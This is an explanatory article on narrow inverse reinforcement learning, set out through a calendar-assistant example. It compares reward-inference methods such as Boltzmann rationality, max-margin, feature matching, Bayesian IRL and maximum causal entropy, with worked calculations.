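# Narrow inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a person's near-term goals by assuming they act roughly optimally

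## What does it mean to infer a person's near-term goals from their actions?

Narrow inverse reinforcement learning is a proposed way to train an AI system to infer what a person is currently trying to do from their actions, assuming that those actions serve the person's purposes fairly well. For example, a calendar assistant might spend several weeks recording how someone schedules meetings. The person turns down Monday at nine, accepts Tuesday at two, and moves one call so that it directly follows another. Before the assistant can book the next meeting on its own, it has to infer the unstated purpose behind these choices, and more than one would fit. The person may be protecting their mornings for a report they have to finish, or they may just dislike mornings.

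According to *Rhythm of Work* (2023), a study of how office workers schedule their time, people picking a meeting slot balance several aims: disturbing existing meetings as little as possible, reducing travel, keeping stretches of time unbroken, and meeting somewhere that suits them. They may not be fully aware of these preferences or able to put them into words. This makes asking them less useful and is one reason to learn from what they do.

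### Cotra's definition

The name comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2018 summarised a plan by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. That March habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommended the summary to readers of the forum LessWrong. Christiano's plan, iterated distillation and amplification, calls for a training method that keeps a system close to the way people already act. Cotra listed narrow inverse reinforcement learning as one such method, alongside plain imitation and a scheme in which a human rates each choice as it comes. The system is to "infer our near-term instrumental values from our actions", on the presumption that the actions are "roughly optimal according to those values". ("Values" here means whatever the person is after. The word has a different, technical sense further down, so "goals" is safer.)

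An instrumental goal is one that a person pursues because it serves something else. The person in the example wants Tuesday morning free to finish the report, wants to finish the report to keep a client, and wants the client for reasons that eventually lead to ends, the things they want for their own sake. Narrow inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers only the goals near the start of this chain. The assistant should learn that the morning has to stay free. It does not need to learn what the person wants out of life, and it should not rearrange the calendar based on a theory about that.

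The only evidence of a person's goals is their behaviour. In an essay on how IRL can go wrong, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans stress that nobody ever observes a person's values directly, so the observer (the system that does the inferring) can't check its guesses against them. Researchers can check such guesses if they invent the people themselves. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented users with different jobs, wrote a set of priority principles for each, and generated a year of clashing meetings from them. Language models then had to choose which meeting each user would accept, given the user's past decisions but not the principles.

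The inference also assumes that the person acts roughly optimally. If they were as likely to pick slots that defeat their purposes as slots that serve them, accepting Tuesday at two would be equally consistent with wanting the morning free and with wanting it interrupted. An action is evidence about goals only if we assume some link between the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this link a behavioural model and point out that the common models all assume people are optimal, or optimal with some noise. "Roughly" leaves room for noise, such as a misclick or a slot accepted in a hurry. The assumption is safer for booking a meeting than for choosing a career, because someone who books badly usually finds out within the week. It can still fail, though, because some people's scheduling errors are consistently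 biased rather than random.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. A *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here means the current calendar and the unanswered requests. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as accepting Tuesday at two. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, the colleague might confirm, or might decline so that the request comes back. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is in effect a complete description of the person's habits. It might say that with this calendar and this request, they take Tuesday at two with probability 0.8 and Wednesday at ten with probability 0.2.

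The *reward function* assigns each state or action a number that represents how good it is in itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies this function and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, as Steinhardt and Evans set up the problem, the observer has a record of states and actions and a decision process with no reward function, and looks for the reward function that would explain the record.

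Reward is easy to confuse with *value*, which is the total reward someone can expect from a state onward. For example, using invented numbers, suppose the person must fit in one meeting tomorrow, at ten o'clock or four. Meeting at ten gets it over with early, for a reward of 3, but it breaks up the morning and the report suffers, so the reward the day after is only 2. Meeting at four is less convenient, for a reward of 2, but it leaves the morning free to finish the report, so the reward the day after is 6.

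Most models also include *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives one step later is multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. A patient person has a γ close to 1.

| Slot | Reward on the day | Reward the day after | Total if γ = 0.9 | Total if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 3 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 16:00 | 2 | 6 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

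The patient person takes four o'clock, the slot with the smaller immediate reward, while the impatient person takes ten o'clock, even though they have the same reward function. The choice switches at a discount factor of γ = 0.25. An observer that looked only at rewards on the day would have to conclude that the patient person had made a mistake or likes late meetings. The observer therefore has to assume or learn a discount factor before it can infer anything definite about rewards from the choice.

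For longer chains of choices the same bookkeeping takes the form of Bellman's equation. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, but with γ for the discount factor, it reads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s to someone who chooses as well as possible from there on, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in that state, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states. The quantity in brackets is the value of the action, Q(s, a), which is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

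In reinforcement learning terms, an end carries reward, and a means has value because it leads to that reward. The person may not enjoy the free morning at all, and may value it only because it gives them time to write the report. An observer that sees the bookings but never the report can't trace this value to a later reward, so it will assign reward to the free morning, as though the person wanted it for its own sake. This error is tolerable in a narrow learner as long as the assistant only books meetings. It becomes a problem once the report is finished and the assistant still keeps the mornings free.

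### Ambitious, narrow, and another kind of narrow

Christiano drew the underlying contrast before Cotra's summary, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which describes two extreme readings of the phrase "learns what I want". On the ambitious reading, the system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue subgoals radically different from the person's own because it judged that these better served what the person really wanted.

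In narrow inverse reinforcement learning, the system learns the subgoals that a person is pursuing now. In Christiano's examples, it learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. It doesn't pursue very different short-term goals to serve the person's long-term ones. It may correct some errors, but only those the person would be able to recognise as errors. For example, a calendar assistant of this kind could undo a double booking, but it could not decline the week's meetings on the grounds that the person would be happier in another job.

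Christiano thought the ambitious version was theoretically appealing but very hard. People are uncertain and inconsistent about much of what the system would have to learn, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and there may be no single fact about what they want in such cases. The system would also have to extrapolate to questions that almost nobody has faced, like which kinds of creatures matter, and Christiano considered it unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. Cotra's summary describes a matching approach, broad inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers deep long-term values from actions, perhaps using a sophisticated model of human psychology and irrationality to choose among the many possible extrapolations. The narrow version replaces that model of irrationality with the assumption that people are doing roughly the right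 thing, which makes the problem much simpler but causes most of the method's difficulties.

The word "narrow" has a second meaning in this literature. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah defined narrow value learning as producing the behaviour we want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Shah deliberately defined it by behaviour rather than inferred preferences, so that systems that simply imitate a person would qualify. Breadth is then a matter of degree. A system that learns what food someone likes is very domain-specific, one that works out their life goals and helps to achieve them is very general, and one that behaves well on every possible input resembles ambitious value learning.

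The two definitions can classify the same system differently. An assistant that worked out people's immediate goals in every situation would be narrow by Christiano's definition but extremely broad by Shah's. A program that had only memorised one person's slot preferences would be narrow by Shah's definition, though it is doubtful whether it would count as learning goals at all. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's essay, noted that Shah's definition includes direct imitation and "approval-directed" agents, which do whatever their overseer would approve of, while Christiano's seemed to exclude both. Shah agreed that the definitions differed, but had reused the term on purpose, feeling that both referred to the same thing. Shah was unsure about the exclusion, because an imitator good enough to work effectively in a domain would need to have learned the instrumental goals there anyway. That may be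 right about very good imitators, but Christiano's definition is the useful one for asking what an observer has learned from a modest amount of data. Below, "narrow" has Christiano's and Cotra's sense, and refers to the kind of goal that the observer infers.

### Inferring a goal and copying an action

The assistant could learn a rule that maps calendars and requests directly to slots, without inferring goals. This is a form of imitation learning called behavioural cloning. Calendar software has long learned from past choices. Mitchell and colleagues' Calendar Apprentice used a decision tree to learn a user's scheduling preferences from experience, and Blum and colleagues later predicted the attributes of calendar events more accurately, according to *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling* (2018). A program can predict such attributes well without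 representing any purpose behind them.

Copying a person's past choices works as long as circumstances stay the same. Suppose the person nearly always books a certain colleague on Tuesdays, because the colleague is in the office that day, and then the colleague's office day moves to Thursday. A system that copied the habit would still propose Tuesday, but one that had correctly inferred the goal, to meet in person without making anyone travel, would propose Thursday, even though it had never seen the person do so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, held that a reward function defines a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does, and carries over better to new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats this judgement when it introduces IRL with the example of self-driving cars. Once the reward function is known, ordinary reinforcement learning can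 also find a policy as good as the expert's or better, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains.

Economists have relied on this kind of inference for decades. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had hardly varied, so past behaviour offered little direct evidence of what people would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do at other rates.

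Shah made a more modest case for IRL over cloning, which was that assuming a goal lies behind the actions lets a system learn from fewer examples and generalise a little. A comment under the essay describes a case where the difference is larger. A person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system can predict the details of X but not of Y. Half the time, a clone attempts Y and does something crazy. A system trained by IRL can learn that X alone earns an acceptable reward, and do only X.

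All this depends on inferring the right reward function, which some purposes don't require. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two uses for the method, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate distinguish sharply between them. The inferred preferences must match the person's real ones if the aim is to learn what that person wants, but they needn't if the aim is to reproduce an expert's behaviour, provided that they help the imitation.

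A reward function can succeed completely at the first and fail at the second. Rawat and Rust construct a trivial example by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose the person books the colleague on Tuesday 80% of the time and on Thursday 20% of the time. The rewards are then log 0.8, about −0.22, and log 0.2, about −1.61. In their model, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, and the exponentials of these two numbers are 0.8 and 0.2. This method would fit any other habits just as perfectly.

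The recipe fails when the colleague moves. In the same model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0 in this state and also zero in every other. What happens after a booking therefore never affects the choice. Even if every Tuesday invitation is now declined, the predicted probability of Tuesday is still 80%. The numbers have the form of a reward function but contain only the old policy, and more records of the person's bookings from before the move would not reveal the mistake.

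## How does the inference work if the person acts roughly optimally?

To infer goals from a record of a person's actions, rather than just copy their habits, the observer needs a set of candidate goals and a rule for how each goal would lead someone to act. The observer works out how good each action would be under each goal, uses a behavioural model to turn those values into action probabilities, and then updates its confidence in the goals based on what the person did. The main published methods differ mostly in their behavioural model, which defines exactly what "roughly optimal" means.

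### Two goals and three slots

Suppose the person has to schedule a meeting, and the calendar offers Tuesday at 9am, Tuesday at 3pm and Thursday. The observer considers two possible goals, meeting early (E) and avoiding clashes with other commitments (C). The invented scores below give the value Q of each slot under each goal. Nothing after the booking matters in this example, so value equals reward.

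| Slot | Score under E | Probability under E | Score under C | Probability under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9am | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Tuesday 3pm | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.468 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.468 |

The probabilities come from *Boltzmann rationality*, a behavioural model in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, use it as a "soft" principle of rationality that leaves room for imperfect planning and unexplained detours. For a person with goal g in state s, it gives

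P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action, and the table uses β = 1. Under goal E, for example, Tuesday at 3pm has probability e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 2.72 / 11.11, which is 0.245. Only differences in value matter here. With β = 1, a slot that is one point better is about 2.7 times as likely, and a slot that is two points better is about 7.4 times as likely.

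The last step is Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal after seeing an action is proportional to the probability of the action under that goal, times the probability the goal had before:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g)

Suppose the observer starts with both goals at 0.5, and the person books Tuesday at 3pm. Goal C then has probability 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.245), or about 0.66. The shift is small because 3pm is a fairly good second choice for someone who wants to meet early. If another meeting comes up with the same three openings and the person takes Thursday, the probability of goal C rises to about 0.91. Thursday is the worst slot under goal E, so choosing it is stronger evidence for goal C.

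How much each booking counts depends on β:

| β | Probability of C after Tuesday 3pm | Probability of C after Thursday as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

At β = 0 the person picks slots at random, so the observer can't learn anything from their bookings. As β grows, the person picks the best slot more reliably, until a single booking is nearly enough to identify their goal. An observer that assumes too high a β therefore becomes certain too quickly, while one that assumes too low a β needs more data than necessary.

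β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the first table has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so no record of bookings can separate a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. In practice the observer has to fix the scale of the rewards or fix β.

A finite β also lets the inference recover from slips. Suppose the person books Tuesday at 3pm and then misclicks and books Tuesday at 9am. With β = 1, the probability of C, the true goal, drops to about 0.15, but a few more bookings can correct this. If the observer assumed perfect choices, the 3pm booking would rule out E and the 9am booking would rule out C, leaving no possible goal. This assumes that slips are random. If the person booked afternoons out of habit, the inference would be consistently biased in one direction.

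### Perfect choices as a set of inequalities

Ng and Russell's 2000 version assumes that the person chooses perfectly, and it shows most clearly what can be inferred from optimality alone. In its simplest form, the observer knows the person's whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and looks for every reward function under which all of the person's actions are optimal.

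Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from Bellman's equation. Suppose that reward depends only on the state. The reward for being in the current state is then the same whatever the person does, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is that the person's own action a* must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would:

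Σ p(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), for every state s and action a

V is the value of carrying on with the person's own policy. If we write the rewards of all the states as a list r, and the transition probabilities under the person's policy as a matrix P*, then, as in Bellman's equation but without the maximum, V = r + γP*V, which solves to V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r. (I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.) Putting this into the inequality, with P_a for the transitions when the person takes action a instead, gives

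(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a

The conditions are linear constraints because the unknown rewards appear only in sums, each multiplied by a known number. Standard software can search through the reward functions that satisfy thousands of such constraints.

Too many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. If every reward is zero, every value is zero, and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. The same is true if every state has a reward of 5, because no action leads to a better state than any other. In lecture slides on the method, Martin lists this first among its problems.

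Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions that most clearly distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives. In the version Martin describes, the observer maximises the gap in value between the person's action and the next best one. Making all the rewards larger also widens this gap, so their size must be capped. The version in slides from Brown University (2024) also includes a penalty that favours reward functions with few non-zero entries.

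Suppose the person always books Tuesday at 3pm, each slot leads to its own outcome, and nothing happens afterward. The constraints require only that 3pm be at least as good as 9am or Thursday. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the gap between 3pm and the other slots is widest when 3pm gets 1 and the others get −1. The observer then subtracts from this gap a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the best answer becomes 1 for 3pm and 0 for the rest. Above 1, the penalty outweighs the gap and the best answer is again all zeros. The observer's answer therefore depends on λ, a setting of the algorithm unrelated to the person.

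There is also little reason to expect a wide gap between a real person's choice and the alternatives. Rawat and Rust report an objection by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. Real demonstrations contain mistakes, and the person often cares about things that the observer's description of the situation leaves out. Someone choosing between two almost equally good time slots shows no wide gap. The inequalities state exactly what optimality implies, but they are a brittle way to infer someone's goals from a calendar.

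### Matching what the person achieves

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng avoided the question of which reward function is the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state. For a calendar these might record whether the morning is free, whether anyone has to travel, and whether an existing meeting has stayed where it was. Writing φ(s) for the list of features and w for the list of unknown weights, the reward is

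r(s) = w · φ(s)

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Because the reward is a sum of this kind, so is the total reward that a policy can expect. It equals w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · φ(s_t) ]

Suppose the assistant finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the person's. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, the policy's total reward differs from the person's by at most ε. This holds for every such set of weights, including the true one, which the assistant never learns. For example, if the person keeps four mornings in five free and the assistant produces the same pattern of free mornings, both earn the same reward from free mornings, however much the person values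 them.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the person a margin of more than ε. A designer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode so that the average features match the person's.

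Abbeel and Ng's method relies much less on the person acting optimally than the inequalities do. It assumes only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and guarantees a policy about as good as the expert's. If the person is bad at protecting their mornings, an assistant that is equally bad at it satisfies the guarantee. Abbeel and Ng also say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

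The guarantee also depends on the list of features being complete. The essay *Goal completion* illustrates this with a rocket that has to dock at a space station. The human pilots accelerate gently for six turns and brake gently for six, because harder acceleration makes the passengers uncomfortable. An observer whose only features are the passing of time and being docked can't represent discomfort. Judged by those features, the best flight accelerates hard and docks in nine turns. The rocket is then docked too soon to match the pilots' features.

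A mixture of two behaviors does match the pilots' expected features, even though no pilot has ever flown in either way. At the start, the rocket chooses at random, making the fast flight with probability γ³ and otherwise never docking. If γ is 0.9, it flies quickly to the station 73% of the time and wanders aimlessly the other 27%. According to the essay, more flights of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is in the features. For a calendar assistant, the missing feature might be that the person dislikes back-to-back calls.

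### Keeping several reward functions in play

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) extends the calculation with goals E and C from two candidates to a whole space of reward functions. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before it sees any behaviour. It then weighs each one by how well it accounts for the record D:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) · Π [ exp(β · Q_r(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_r(s, a′)) ]

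The Π multiplies one Boltzmann probability for each state-action pair in the record. There are usually far too many reward functions to check one by one, so the observer samples them with a random walk that visits each one roughly in proportion to its probability.

The result is a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer. The all-zero reward function is still a candidate, but it makes every slot equally likely, so the chance of a person booking Tuesday at 3pm ten times in a row would be about 1 in 59,000. A reward function that favours 3pm makes the same record far more probable. The inequalities could not show this difference, since they only sort reward functions into possible and impossible.

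According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the older max-margin algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, meaning that most rewards are expected to be close to zero. The penalty λ therefore reflects an assumption that people care about few things. The Bayesian version makes such assumptions explicit, but they can still be wrong.

In this model the person makes errors when acting but doesn't plan for them. The formula uses the ordinary Q from Bellman's equation, which assumes perfect choices from the next step onward. So someone who misclicks one time in ten chooses today's slot as though they would never misclick again. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as optimisation error, and contrast it with models in which the values include the effect of later randomness.

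Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because it must solve the planning problem again for every reward function the sampler tries. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple settings, such as problems with a small number of separate states.

### Assuming as little as possible

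Ziebart arrived at nearly the same choice rule from a different starting point. Many policies match the person's feature expectations, as the rocket showed, and some are bizarre. Ziebart proposed picking the most random policy that matches, based on the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, we pick the probability distribution that fits the data and has the highest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, because any other choice would add structure that the data don't support.

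In the current form, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, the observer looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ −Σ γᵗ · log π(a_t | s_t) ], subject to μ(π) = μ_person

The quantity to maximise is the causal entropy. It adds up how unpredictable the policy's choice is at each step, given only what someone acting at that step could know. The constraint says that the policy must achieve what the person achieves, feature by feature. Gleave and Toyer derive the solution, which turns out to be a Boltzmann policy:

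π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The weights w come from solving the problem rather than being assumed at the start. They are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints, and they serve as the reward weights. The model needs no separate β, because scaling all the weights has the same effect as changing β.

The observer finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them. It first works backward from the end to compute Q and V for the current weights, then runs forward to predict how much of each feature a person with those weights would accumulate. It compares this prediction with the record, raising the weight on free mornings if the person had more of them than predicted, or lowering the weight on avoiding travel if they travelled more than predicted. It stops when the prediction matches the record. Rawat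 and Rust show that the resulting weights also make the observed choices most probable, so the entropy argument and ordinary statistical fitting give the same weights.

This model gives every action some probability, so no record of a person's actions is impossible under it. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often fail to choose the best action in complex tasks. The method also works on larger problems than Bayesian IRL does, and later versions have learned rewards from the pixels of simple grid worlds and for simulated robots. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues, in an early application to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing.

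The "causal" version corrects a flaw in Ziebart's first version of 2008, which maximised the entropy of the entire sequence of states and actions, including the randomness of the world as well as the person's. Suppose two slots are equally good on average, but the colleague always confirms the first, while the second leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. That uncertainty adds log 2, about 0.69, to the entropy, so the model predicts that the person is twice as likely to pick the second slot as the first. Gleave and Toyer describe the result as a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. If the person picks the two slots equally often, an observer using this model will wrongly conclude that they dislike the uncertain one. The two versions agree when actions have certain outcomes.

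The formula for V also differs from Bellman's, using the logarithm of a sum instead of the maximum. Two continuations worth 1 each have a combined value of 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, where Bellman's equation would give 1. Having more good options counts as a benefit. Suppose Tuesday has one opening and Thursday has two, all equally good. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the two days have equal value, so the person picks Tuesday half the time and each Thursday slot a quarter of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the person picks each slot a third of the time.

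Rawat and Rust treat the first pattern as a defect, called label bias, because paths with fewer branches come out as more probable even when their rewards are equal. It seems less clear that this is a defect when the person is choosing a slot in a calendar. Someone who compares all the open slots at once should produce thirds, but someone who picks a day first and then an hour might produce the half and the quarters. The observer can't work out from the mathematics which way a person chooses, and would need to know something about how people book meetings.

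### What an odd choice means

Economists derived the same Boltzmann formula in a third way. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the reward for each action includes a part, ε(a), that only the person can see. The person always takes the best action, which is the one with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to an observer exactly like Boltzmann choices, and a large β means that the hidden parts vary little.

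So one formula has three interpretations. If the person books Thursday although Tuesday looked better, the choice is an error in Ramachandran and Amir's model. In the economists' model, it was the right choice for a reason that isn't in the data, perhaps a dentist's appointment. In the maximum entropy model, it reflects either that the observer assumes no more than it knows or, read literally, that the person likes variety. Rawat and Rust doubt the literal reading because it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy.

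The predicted bookings can be the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. If Thursday was a slip, a helpful assistant would suggest moving the meeting, but if the person had a hidden reason for choosing it, the assistant should leave the booking alone. The formula can't distinguish a slip from a good reason, so Christiano's rule that a narrow system corrects only errors the person would recognise is a sensible precaution.

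### Inferring a goal from a list

Most of these methods search over reward functions of any shape. People watching each other seem to consider only a few recognisable aims and ask which would make sense of what they see. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled this as Bayes' rule over a list of goals, as in the example with E and C, and compared the results with human judgements. *Inverse planning* means running a model of planning backwards, from actions to goals.

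In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked locations, A, B and C. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each location was to be the goal. In some mazes, a wall had a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought B was unlikely to be the goal, because the gap was the shorter way there. When the wall had no gap, the same path did not count against B. Participants' inferences depended on what the dot could have done but didn't, as in the Thursday booking example above.

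In the second experiment, another 16 participants looked back over a finished path and judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw several complete paths and judged which way the dot would go from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three inverse planning models and a rule of thumb that used only the dot's latest move. The numbers are correlations with the participants' judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

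| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse planning model did very well in every experiment, but it was a different model in the third. In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well, with 0.96 against 0.97. It failed mainly in a few cases where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was clear, so inverse planning was unnecessary for most of the paths. The third experiment is better evidence for inverse planning, because anyone predicting a path from a new starting place needs some idea of what the dot is trying to reach.

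These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether the inferred goals are correct. They support the claim that people interpret behaviour by assuming it is approximately optimal, at least when they watch dots move through mazes. They don't show that human behaviour is approximately optimal, and Baker and colleagues suggest that movement through space may be an unusually favourable case.

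The failure of the single-goal model matters for a narrow learner because the goals it tries to infer are the kind that change. When I multiplied the evidence from Tuesday and Thursday, I assumed that the goal was the same on both days.

If there is instead a one-in-four chance that the person switches to the other goal between the two bookings, the probability of C after both is about 0.88 rather than 0.91. The older booking counts for less because the person's goal may have changed since then.

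The single-goal model fitted the first experiment best with a β of only 0.5, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals. If the dot has one fixed goal, the observer can only explain a detour as careless movement. A low β can therefore be a sign that the list of goals is too short and the observer is treating purposeful behaviour as noise.

Subgoals come closest to what Christiano and Cotra wanted a narrow system to learn. In their earlier paper, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a mouse running to cheese from several starting points. In one condition, the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot. After the first run, participants expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting point, but with each further run they grew more confident that it would go through the spot again. Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. The simple goal of getting to the cheese has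 a higher prior probability, but each detour through the same spot is much more probable if the spot is part of the goal.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

All these methods except the bare inequalities need the value of each action under many candidate goals, and calculating those values takes the most computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the computation for one round of Bellman's equation is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the observer keeps track of. A working week with 40 one-hour slots, each free or busy, has 2⁴⁰ possible calendars, which is about a trillion. The observer would have to go through them repeatedly for every reward function it tried.

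A short planning horizon avoids most of this. If the observer assumes that the person looks only a few steps ahead, it can start from the present calendar and ignore any the person couldn't reach in time. With three slots to offer and two possible replies from the colleague, there are 6 outcomes after one step, 36 after two, and about 60 million after ten. At a horizon of one step, the value of an action is just its immediate reward, so no planning is needed and the inference reduces to the calculation with goals E and C.

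The computation runs backward from the horizon. At the last step, Q is the immediate reward. One step earlier, it is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the last step, and so on back to the present. Gleave and Toyer point out that when the horizon is fixed, the policy can depend on the time as well as the state. That suits near-term goals, since a person with a report due on Friday may keep Thursday morning free even if they would have given up a free morning on Monday.

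Discounting produces a similar cut-off even when there is no fixed end. Abbeel and Ng calculate how many steps the observer has to follow before the remaining rewards can change the total by no more than ε. If rewards are at most 1 and ε is 0.1, the observer has to follow 5 steps for γ = 0.5, 44 for γ = 0.9 and 688 for γ = 0.99. The number of recorded episodes their guarantee requires also grows, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 25. This is partly because ε stays fixed while the maximum total reward grows from 2 to 10.

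IRL can sometimes work over long horizons. Rawat and Rust describe a version for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using 360 million parameters. But a road network has a known layout, and drivers' destinations are on record. The consequences of a meeting over the following year are much harder to model, and narrow IRL doesn't require modeling them.

However, the observer can misread someone who plans further ahead than it does. In the earlier example, meeting at ten brings rewards of 3 on the day and 2 the day after, while meeting at four brings 2 and then 6. An observer that looks two days ahead, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, gives the four o'clock slot a probability of 0.93. One that looks only at the day itself gives it 0.27. If the person keeps choosing four o'clock, the second observer will eventually fit those choices by raising its estimate of the reward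 for late meetings.

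## Can actions show whether a goal is a means or an end?

An observer that looks only one day ahead wrongly attributes the report's reward to late meetings. Looking further ahead would correct that mistake. But even if the person always chooses as well as possible, and the observer has a complete record of their choices and knows exactly how goals lead to actions, many reward functions will still fit the record, including some that reward the means and others that reward the end. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think we should expect this, because people can have several reasons for doing the same thing.

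### Moving a reward from the end to the means

Suppose someone asks the person for a meeting tomorrow morning. The person can accept and get the meeting over with, or decline and keep the morning free. In a free morning, they can write their report or answer email. The rewards below are invented, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| What the person does | Reward if they want the report | Reward if they want the free morning |
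|---|---|---|
| Accepts the meeting | 4 | 4 |
| Declines it and keeps the morning free | 0 | 9 |
| Writes the report in the free morning | 10 | 0 |
| Answers email in the free morning | 0 | −10 |

If the person wants the report, declining is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the report follows one step later, and accepting is worth 4. If they want the free morning, declining gives 9 immediately and writing the report adds nothing, so the values are again 9 and 4. Once the morning is free, writing is worth 10 more than answering email in both cases. The two people would make the same choices, and if they were Boltzmann-rational, they would also make the same mistakes equally often.

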